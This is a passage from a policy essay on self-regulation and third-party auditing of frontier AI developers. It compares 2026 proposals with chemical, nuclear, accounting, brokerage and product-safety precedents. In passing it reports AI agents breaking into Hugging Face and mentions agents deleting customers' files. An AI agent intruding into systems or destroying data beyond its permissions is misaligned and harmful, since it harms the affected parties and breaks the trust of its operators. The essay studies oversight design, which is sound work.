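| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Each company, for itself | None in law | Each company promises to hire an external auditor |
| UK assurance consortium (2025 plan) | Professional bodies, standards organisations and others | Convened by government | None | Would develop a code of ethics and a list of skills for auditors |

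### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders gave it four aims: advancing safety research, identifying good practices, sharing knowledge with governments and researchers, and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change. These aims did not include checking whether members keep their promises.

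The Forum mostly publishes technical reports and shorter briefs on how to test for dangerous abilities, design safeguards and write safety policies. Its report on third-party assessments explains what outside assessors can do for a developer, but each developer decides whether to hire any. In 2025 the members agreed to share information with each other about weaknesses in their models and threats from attackers. A research fund linked to the Forum started with more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists.

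This work can make audits easier. If the members agree on a good way to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, an auditor can start from that test. But if a member then runs a weak version of the test, the Forum has no authority to demand the member's records or impose a penalty.

It may be better that the Forum doesn't audit. Its members fund and run it, so an auditor who criticised a member would be criticising a company that helps pay their salary. Companies might also tell each other less about their security holes if the Forum audited them.

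### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies have publicly confirmed very little about their new body, apart from the joint work on Hassabis's idea that OpenAI acknowledged in September, according to The Straits Times. The name and nearly all the details come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information later that month. The fullest public summary of what they said is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to these accounts, the authority would:

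- support third-party tests of models before their release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- work out what the safety promises that developers have already made require in practice
- certify independent auditors and the organisations they work for.

In these accounts, the authority would hold parts of the auditing mandate, setting standards and approving auditors. Nothing suggests that it would also choose or pay its members' auditors, so each company would presumably still hire its own from a list that the companies' joint body had approved.

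That is almost the opposite of a levy fund with outside criteria. A certificate might keep out incompetent auditors, but it would do much less to reduce a company's incentive to pick a lenient one.

It is less clear whether the authority would test models. In mid-September, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks about a body that would test advanced models before deployment. By 24 September the working group was still debating whether the authority should run any tests itself, because the Commerce Department's CAISI already does some of this work. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. The group hadn't settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

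Certifying auditors would be only a small step toward the coordination in testing and auditing that Amodei called for in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Three companies could all hire certified auditors, yet those auditors could examine different things, have different access, and publish on different terms.

#### Who would run it?

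The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, 李 reports. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers were Elizabeth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not formally contacted some of these people, and others may no longer be under consideration.

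The last two names show how hard it is to find qualified people without ties. METR is one of the organisations the authority might certify. If its founder advised the authority, other auditors could reasonably ask whether the qualifications favoured METR. Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI while sitting on the board of the foundation that oversees it.

The chief executive probably matters less than the makeup of the board, which public reporting hasn't covered. A respected former official could give the authority credibility as chief executive but lack the board votes to publish an unfavorable report.

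#### Who would it cover?

The authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Its planners don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The planners haven't decided how membership would work, so it is hard to see how the authority would get a non-member to hand over a model.

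Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially those that publish their models' weights. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Gomez has his own interest here, since Cohere competes with these companies, but his complaint is fair because the body has three founders and no published rules for joining.

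A participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work raised another objection, telling The Information that new organisations don't necessarily solve the problem. Companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry about risk. Since all three companies already belong to the Forum, they will need to show what the new authority can do that the Forum can't. Enforcement would be the obvious answer, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out.

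As far as anyone has said publicly, the authority was still only a plan in early December.

### The government watchdog that came first

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind originally wanted the government involved. On 17 June 2026 their heads called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Hassabis published his proposal in July, and news emerged within days that the Trump administration was considering something similar.

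Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from industry. Like FINRA, it would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. At the time, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials hadn't said what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, or how the SEC would supervise companies that were still private.

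AI companies had practical reasons to welcome a regulator. In June, new US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A standing body with known procedures would at least have told them what to expect. Wall Street firms also wanted such a body, to reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

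But Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly questioned new AI regulation. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

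The plan therefore seems dormant. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", so he seems unlikely to revive it soon.

#### What the design advice means for the new authority

The Council on Foreign Relations published its advice on 23 July, when the government and the industry still looked likely to agree. It thought a FINRA-style body reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but that the difficult part was settling what the proposals had left open. It listed five unresolved questions, which apply at least as well to an authority without government oversight.

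| Question | The Council's concern | The Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies paying their own evaluators resembles the paid-for credit ratings that lost public trust in 2008 | Three developers are setting it up; funding and board unannounced |
| National security | Findings could be secrets in themselves. The body could turn into a branch of the intelligence services, or avoid the subject and miss dangerous abilities | Split of work with CAISI undecided |
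| Legitimacy | Allies may not accept an American industry body, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality | Concerned with safety and security |
| Access and talent | Companies decide what evaluators see, one release at a time, and employ most of the experts | No published access rights |
| Measurement | Models outgrow tests, and a certificate goes stale when the system changes | Would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation |

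The Council's first recommendation is to separate three jobs from the start, in both structure and funding: defining what counts as safe, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. The planned authority would define what counts as safe and might also evaluate models. Its founders could follow the Council's advice by keeping the shared tools and incident reports in the authority and handing the standards to a separately funded group. They may not want to, because they would give up the power that makes the authority worth controlling.

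Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, does not much regret the loss of the government plan. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that a federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, because a Supreme Court decision in June lets the president dismiss the head of almost any federal agency. By September, he notes, the Treasury wanted its version of FINRA to report to a Treasury official. He would rather have an independent board write the standards and a corps of auditors check that developers follow them.

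His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was more or less a club. Then the SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its members left their firms to work full-time, and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

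This is a good precedent for how an industry body can become independent, but the change depended heavily on a regulator. The accountants gave up control because they wanted SEC recognition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can launch their authority without anyone's recognition, so they would need another reason to give up control of it. A law that accepted the authority's certificates only after such a reform might be enough.

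### The White House accord

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which appears as SpaceX in the later commitments. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a new regulator, signed for Meta and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

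The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should have when they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into computer systems.
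2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

In the weapons case, the filter that blocks dangerous questions belongs to the first layer. An internal team would test it, an outsider would assess it, and directors would hear from both. This structure is sensible and would be familiar to large banks. The board committee is particularly useful because the managers in charge of a model's release might find it easy to bury an audit report that went only to them.

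The auditor must assess whether the company's controls work, but the accord doesn't clearly require checking whether the company chose the right controls and applied them to every model. A good auditor would point out any gaps anyway. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company meet the requirement with a few weeks of model testing and no review of its records or decisions.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A public promise may already have some legal weight, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but nobody has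 tested that with this accord.

#### The December deadlines

The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a set of deadlines that it had agreed with the six companies, through a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he knows FINRA well. Stan lists the commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
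- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards need to be in place. The auditor could point out gaps in a draft, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own advice. And since each company writes its own standards, favourable reports on six companies could all mean different things.

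The companies also had only four weeks to hire someone. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with several evaluators and could perhaps name one of them. A company without such evaluators would struggle to choose a specialist, negotiate access and check for conflicts of interest before the new year. Hiring an accounting or consulting firm that already works for it would be much quicker. A short deadline therefore favours the auditors with the closest existing ties to the client, much as the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act went mostly to large firms.

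Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, and still let the work run past the release of its next model. Even a deadline for a short first report, say the end of March, would make the promise easier to check.

Desai wants the signatories themselves to define the terms the accord leaves undefined. They could set minimum qualifications for auditors and have an independent reviewer check the quality of the audits. Auditors would disclose commercial relationships before starting work. At almost no cost, their reports would also state which safeguards they had examined and which they had left out.

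The Standards Authority could supply some of these definitions, but probably not in time for the first round. Even if it opened in early 2027 as planned, it would need time to write the qualifications and examine candidates. The six companies would already have their auditors by then, and the authority might be under pressure to certify them. The accord's signatories could also write the definitions, since they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Their meetings include Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which are not in the authority's working group. The meetings also give the companies that opposed a regulator a say in what the audits should cover.

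### Britain's attempt to build a profession

The UK government started with the auditors rather than the companies. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the wider business of checking all kinds of AI systems. The department planned to bring together a consortium that included professional bodies and standards and accreditation organisations, and that AI developers would not run.

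The consortium's early tasks were to write a voluntary code of ethics, work out what skills assurers need, and set out what information they should get from the companies they examine. A certification or registration scheme for individual professionals could follow. The government also announced an £11 million fund for developing new assurance methods, separate from the budget of its AI Security Institute.

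It makes sense to start by certifying auditors, because experts can agree that an auditor should know how to test a safeguard and shouldn't own shares in the client well before they agree on how safe a model has to be. A mixed membership also avoids the most obvious problem with the American plan, because no developer could threaten the certificate of an auditor who had embarrassed it.

But the British consortium would have no way to make a company buy an audit or open its records. Its scope is also broad. Checking hiring software for bias and testing whether a frontier model gives help with weapons require different training, and there are far more jobs of the first kind, so a general qualification could easily fail to show that someone can do the second. More than a year after the roadmap came out, frontier AI auditors still have no authoritative accreditation in Britain or anywhere else.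 The six companies looking for an auditor in December 2026 therefore couldn't use the British scheme to find one.

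## Have industry bodies policed their members well elsewhere?

None of these AI bodies has a track record yet, but companies in other industries have policed one another for decades, with very mixed results. Responsible Care, a safety programme of the US chemical industry, is probably the case most like the current plans for AI, because it also started with promises and no real penalties.

### Responsible Care

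In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care code and made it a condition of membership. Nash notes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or out of control.

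The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to cut pollution by any set amount. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded itself once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

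King and Lenox could test whether this worked because US law has required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They measured each company's performance in four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
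2. For each type of plant in each year, they estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant with a given number of employees: expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size².
3. They subtracted the expected emissions from the actual ones and put the differences on a common scale. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving large plants more weight, and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

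Suppose a plant emits 130 units when similar plants emit 100. The next year it emits 120, but similar plants emit 80. The plant has become cleaner, yet the gap between it and similar plants has grown from 30 units to 40.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, after King and Lenox allowed for company size, public visibility and other differences. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used a stricter method that compares each company only with itself over time. They therefore warn against concluding that membership made companies worse, but are more confident that it didn't make them better.

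The companies that joined were also dirtier than similar companies to begin with. They may have had the most to gain from a respectable label. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", since a common standard makes good and bad companies look alike.

The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their old pace, possibly because the programme drew more outside attention to companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier. The study doesn't cover accidents, the original source of public fear.

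Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied both. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants, but cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent. One possible explanation is that explosions destroy a company's own equipment and kill its staff, so it will use good advice from its peers on preventing them. It has much less reason to act on advice about pollution that harms other people. If so, AI developers might learn from each other how to stop agents deleting customers' files, but do less about risks to third parties.

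The industry added outside checks later. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that by 2002 it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members also had to have outside auditors certify their management systems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report crediting his research with helping the programme achieve its promise, but this praise doesn't measure the reform's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data come from before certification took hold, so they can't show whether it worked either.

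### Nuclear power

The US nuclear industry responded more forcefully to a similar scare. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended that the industry create its own safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979.

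INPO sends teams of experienced plant staff, many on loan from other utilities, to inspect every US nuclear plant. Around 2010 they inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months (Oil & Gas Journal, *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*). The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

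INPO rates each plant, and the utilities' chief executives hear one another's results at a private meeting. A bad rating is embarrassing and can be expensive, because the industry's collective insurer considers the ratings. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

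INPO's peer pressure is backed by the NRC's power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. Peer pressure alone has sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect, until the NRC closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

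The utilities accepted such intrusive inspections because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. As one chief executive told his peers after Three Mile Island, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain that there are other ways to generate electricity, so after one bad accident the public could decide to close every nuclear plant. Under US law, the utilities also share the bill for a large accident at any one plant. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, thinks a plant that wasn't an INPO member would be nearly impossible to insure.

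The results look impressive. The US has had no major nuclear accident since 1979. Its reactors produced under 50 per cent of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. According to Camacho, a 1998 MIT modelling study found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

But every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The industry also went through deregulation and mergers, which the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked to a rise of about 10 per cent in plants' output. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, credits the utilities and the NRC alongside INPO in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's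 *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO probably helped a good deal, but how much is mostly a matter of opinion.

### Accountants reviewing accountants

The US accounting profession began reviewing its own work in 1977, after a series of corporate scandals led Congress to consider regulating auditors. A firm that audited listed companies had to have another accounting firm examine its quality controls every three years. The largest firms reviewed each other. A Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of respected outsiders, watched over the system but depended on the profession for its money.

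In 25 years, none of the largest firms failed a review. By the end there were only five such firms, and one that failed a competitor could expect a harsh review when its own turn came.

In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that auditors at PricewaterhouseCoopers had committed more than 8,000 breaches of the rules against owning shares in their clients. When the SEC asked the Public Oversight Board to look for similar problems at other firms, the profession's leaders refused to pay for the investigation. The board had distinguished members but no budget of its own, so it could do little.

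The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Later in December 2001, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report after a peer review that hadn't covered the Enron audit.

In July 2002 Congress replaced this system with the PCAOB, the board that now inspects the auditors of listed companies. At most two of its five members may be accountants. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund it, so the audit firms it inspects can't cut off its budget. Reformers who want a PCAOB for AI mostly have this independence in mind.

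The new inspectors judged that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The sample isn't typical, because the inspectors partly choose risky audits, but the results still contrast sharply with 25 years of clean reports.

Phillip Lamoreaux tested whether the inspections improve audits by comparing foreign auditors whose governments allowed PCAOB inspections with those whose governments refused. Auditors who were open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. This is better evidence than exists for almost any of the industry bodies, and it favours inspectors whom the profession doesn't control.

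### Brokers

Stockbrokers have policed each other under federal supervision for even longer. A 1938 law allowed them to form the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which could investigate its members, fine them and expel them. It also ran the Nasdaq stock market, so it was policing the dealers who made its market successful.

Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to enforce its rules. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to separate its regulatory work from the market. Dealers paid about $1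 billion to settle lawsuits.

The NASD could impose strong sanctions and had a government supervisor, but it still missed a practice that two academics found in public data. It seems to have lacked the will to look, and more powers would not easily fix that.

In 2007 the NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, the model for several 2026 proposals on AI. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, and firms can hardly do business without joining. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 per cent of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Of those who lost their jobs over misconduct, 44 per cent found another job in the industry within a year. Keeping such records at all is an achievement, but FINRA has let many repeat offenders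 stay in the industry.

### Bodies that police somebody else

In the remaining two cases, the companies behind the inspections were not the ones under inspection.

Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests a manufacturer's product, lets the manufacturer use the UL mark, and keeps visiting the factory unannounced. If the product no longer meets the standard, UL withdraws the mark. Losing it can be a serious penalty because many retailers, electrical inspectors and workplace rules require a mark from an approved laboratory.

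UL can also write standards quickly. In the winter of 2015–16, the US consumer safety agency received reports of 52 hoverboard fires in under three months. UL began certifying hoverboards' electrical systems early in 2016, and within weeks the agency told sellers to meet UL's standard.

Many people credit UL with making electrical goods safer, but building codes, materials and smoke alarms improved over the same years, so it's hard to tell how much UL contributed. UL's tests have also been open to cheating. In about 1980, the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the company had obtained UL's mark for its circuit breakers by deception. By then, the breakers, which are supposed to prevent fires, were in millions of homes.

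The Bangladesh Accord followed a much worse disaster. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building without reporting that it was unsafe. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord, a five-year contract to inspect and repair the factories that supplied the brands. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

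The accord's engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published the results. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Each brand paid according to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the accord had to stop buying from it, which happened to roughly a hundred factories. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. They did so twice, and one brand settled for $2.3 million.

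By 2018 the factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. That figure comes from the accord itself, and many repairs missed their deadlines, but repairs such as fixing a fire door are fairly easy to check. A rival group of mostly North American brands, with no union seats on its board, also inspected factories. Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial with that group in 84 factories. The factories that the group pressed to set up safety committees of workers and managers complied better with the law and became slightly safer. So pressure from buyers can work even without unions in charge, although the trial tested a much smaller change than the accord's repairs.

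### What the better bodies had

| Body | Does one company's accident hurt the others? | Heaviest penalty | Government behind it | Who controls it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | Yes, through reputation | Expulsion, never used | None enforcing the codes | The companies | No gain on pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | Yes, severely | Costlier insurance; a report to the NRC | Strong | The companies | Very good record; INPO's share unproven |
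| Accountants' peer review | Somewhat | Never used on a large firm | SEC, mostly at a distance | The profession | Failed at Andersen |
| NASD and FINRA | Only a little | Loss of the right to trade | SEC, increasingly involved | Dealers at first; now a public majority | Mixed, better after 1996 |
| UL | Insurers pay for the fires | Loss of the mark | Workplace rules and building codes | Insurers at first | Widely trusted, little measured |
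| Bangladesh Accord | Yes, through brands' reputations | Loss of orders | Courts can enforce the contract | Brands and unions | Most hazards fixed |

Penalties seem to matter most, since the two bodies that never used their heaviest penalty on an important member did worst. Shared exposure gives companies a reason to set up a body, but the chemical companies also shared a reputation, and that wasn't enough to make their body police them well. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by improving public opinion instead of the companies' conduct.

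Industry bodies appear to police their members better when outsiders help govern them, but INPO is an exception. Its board consists entirely of nuclear executives, according to World Nuclear News. INPO may manage without outsiders on its board because the NRC and the insurer can both see how the plants perform and have their own reasons to care. King and Lenox conclude that penalties probably need to come from "informed outsiders", which INPO has in the NRC and the insurer.

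The policing body should also stay out of lobbying. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that the American Petroleum Institute, which writes safety standards for oil companies, had led the effort to stop the government from requiring safety management systems offshore. A body that lobbies Congress against stricter rules can hardly tell its members that they need them.

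### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI meets these conditions rather badly at the moment.

AI companies are less exposed to each other's accidents than nuclear utilities were. Taylor and Wolak explain that banks faced only a limited backlash after the 2008 financial crisis because people considered finance essential. AI is becoming essential too, as more people and governments depend on it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic still took in $17 billion that quarter. A much worse accident could change this, but only after people had been harmed.

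Competition is also much stronger in AI. When INPO began, most utilities had their own territories and governments regulated their prices, so a utility gained little by skimping on safety and lost little by sharing what it knew. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an audit finding about one of them could help another win a contract. Weil's proposal for shared liability for catastrophes would give developers some of the stake in each other's safety that they now lack.

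No AI body has a credible penalty yet, and the planned Standards Authority had announced none when Stan wrote about it in September. Customers may be a better source of penalties. If large hospitals, banks and government departments signed a contract to buy only from audited developers, as the clothing brands did with factories, a developer that refused an audit would risk losing their business. The customers' lawyers would have to make sure the contract didn't amount to an illegal boycott. The contract would also put little pressure on a developer that sells mainly to the public.

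The regulator that would back up an industry auditor is weak in the United States, where CAISI can't demand access to a model or fine a company. The EU's AI Office can do both, so it could play a role like the NRC's for developers that sell in Europe. A developer would have good reason to take a bad report seriously if the industry auditor shared it with the AI Office.

Information is the hardest condition to meet. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care wasn't working only because the government made every plant, member or not, report its emissions. AI has no equivalent requirement, so a consortium could fail for years without anyone being able to prove it. Lawmakers could start by requiring companies to report serious incidents and near misses, which would be useful no matter who does the auditing.

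INPO is struggling to get newcomers to join. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit when nobody knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of these startups come from Silicon Valley, and their founders, like most AI founders, haven't lived through an accident that threatened their business.

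### Regulators get captured too

A strong regulator would help, but regulators can also end up serving the companies they oversee. Taylor and Wolak describe how this happened with Fannie Mae, the mortgage company at the centre of the 2008 crisis. It found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives, donated to groups that had been asking for tighter rules, and paid famous economists to argue that it posed little risk to taxpayers. It had good reason to pay for this influence, since a congressional study estimated that government support added about $2 billion to its profits.

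The NRC has faced similar accusations. POGO, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the agency dismissed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring plants to do anything. The count doesn't prove capture, since some of these issues may not have needed a new rule. Congress's auditors at the GAO investigated whether the NRC was letting INPO do the NRC's job. They found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although it sometimes didn't issue a warning when INPO had already issued one.

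In 2026 the NRC is cutting back on oversight at the White House's direction, and its chair has justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, according to Camacho. INPO's success could therefore weaken the regulator that makes INPO effective. After a few good years, an AI consortium would give politicians the same excuse to cut oversight.

The PCAOB's independence didn't fully protect it either. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. They had help from former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired and from one employee still at the PCAOB who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. A frontier AI developer could learn an auditor's secret test questions in much the same way, because evaluators and developers recruit from the same few hundred people.

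### The 2026 argument over self-regulation

Graham Steele draws on the financial industry's record in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI governance, but never all of it. He also worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The history mostly supports him. Even INPO, the best example of self-regulation, is backed by a government regulator, and the Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that self-policing should supplement government oversight, not replace it.

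Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US telecoms regulator now at the Brookings Institution, makes a related case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026). He wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, he objects that the White House accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Responsible Care had the same flaw, since each company set its own targets and graded itself.

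The best reply is that these criticisms apply much less to supervised bodies than to voluntary ones. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision. According to Lawfare, such a body would differ from the Frontier Model Forum in having legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. This is a good answer to Wheeler, but it concedes most of his point, because no AI body has any of the three. The NASD had all three in practice by the 1990s and still let its dealers overcharge investors, so even a supervised body needs a board that its members don't dominate.

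A second reply, made in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), is that a FINRA-style body may suit AI because the technology changes faster than federal agencies write rules. UL's quick work on a hoverboard standard supports this. But a quickly written standard only helps if somebody enforces it, and a government agency enforced that one.

Some supporters of self-regulation fear the opposite problem, that the government will take over. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how the SEC gradually came to decide more of the brokers' rules and review more of their organisations' decisions. It accepts that some of this was justified, because these organisations can fine companies and shut them out of the market. In 2024 a federal appeals court also favoured more government oversight, holding that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to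 review the decision. If Congress gave an AI body the power to put a developer out of business, judges would probably want a government agency to check how it used that power.

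## Could the state license the auditors instead?

Industry bodies have mostly worked best when backed by a government agency, so a government might prefer to leave the AI companies out and license private auditors itself. Auditors would compete for clients, but they would need a licence to do the work, and the government could revoke it. Most of the serious audit bills in the US Congress in 2026 use some version of this idea.

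### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought that governments were too slow and too short of expertise to write detailed technical rules, but that companies regulating themselves would answer to nobody. Their system works roughly like this:

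1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a limit on the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.
2. Private regulators design their own ways of achieving that outcome and apply for a licence.
3. Every developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.
4. The government checks whether each regulator's clients achieve the outcome, and suspends or revokes the licence if they don't.

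The bills of 2026 call the private regulator an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

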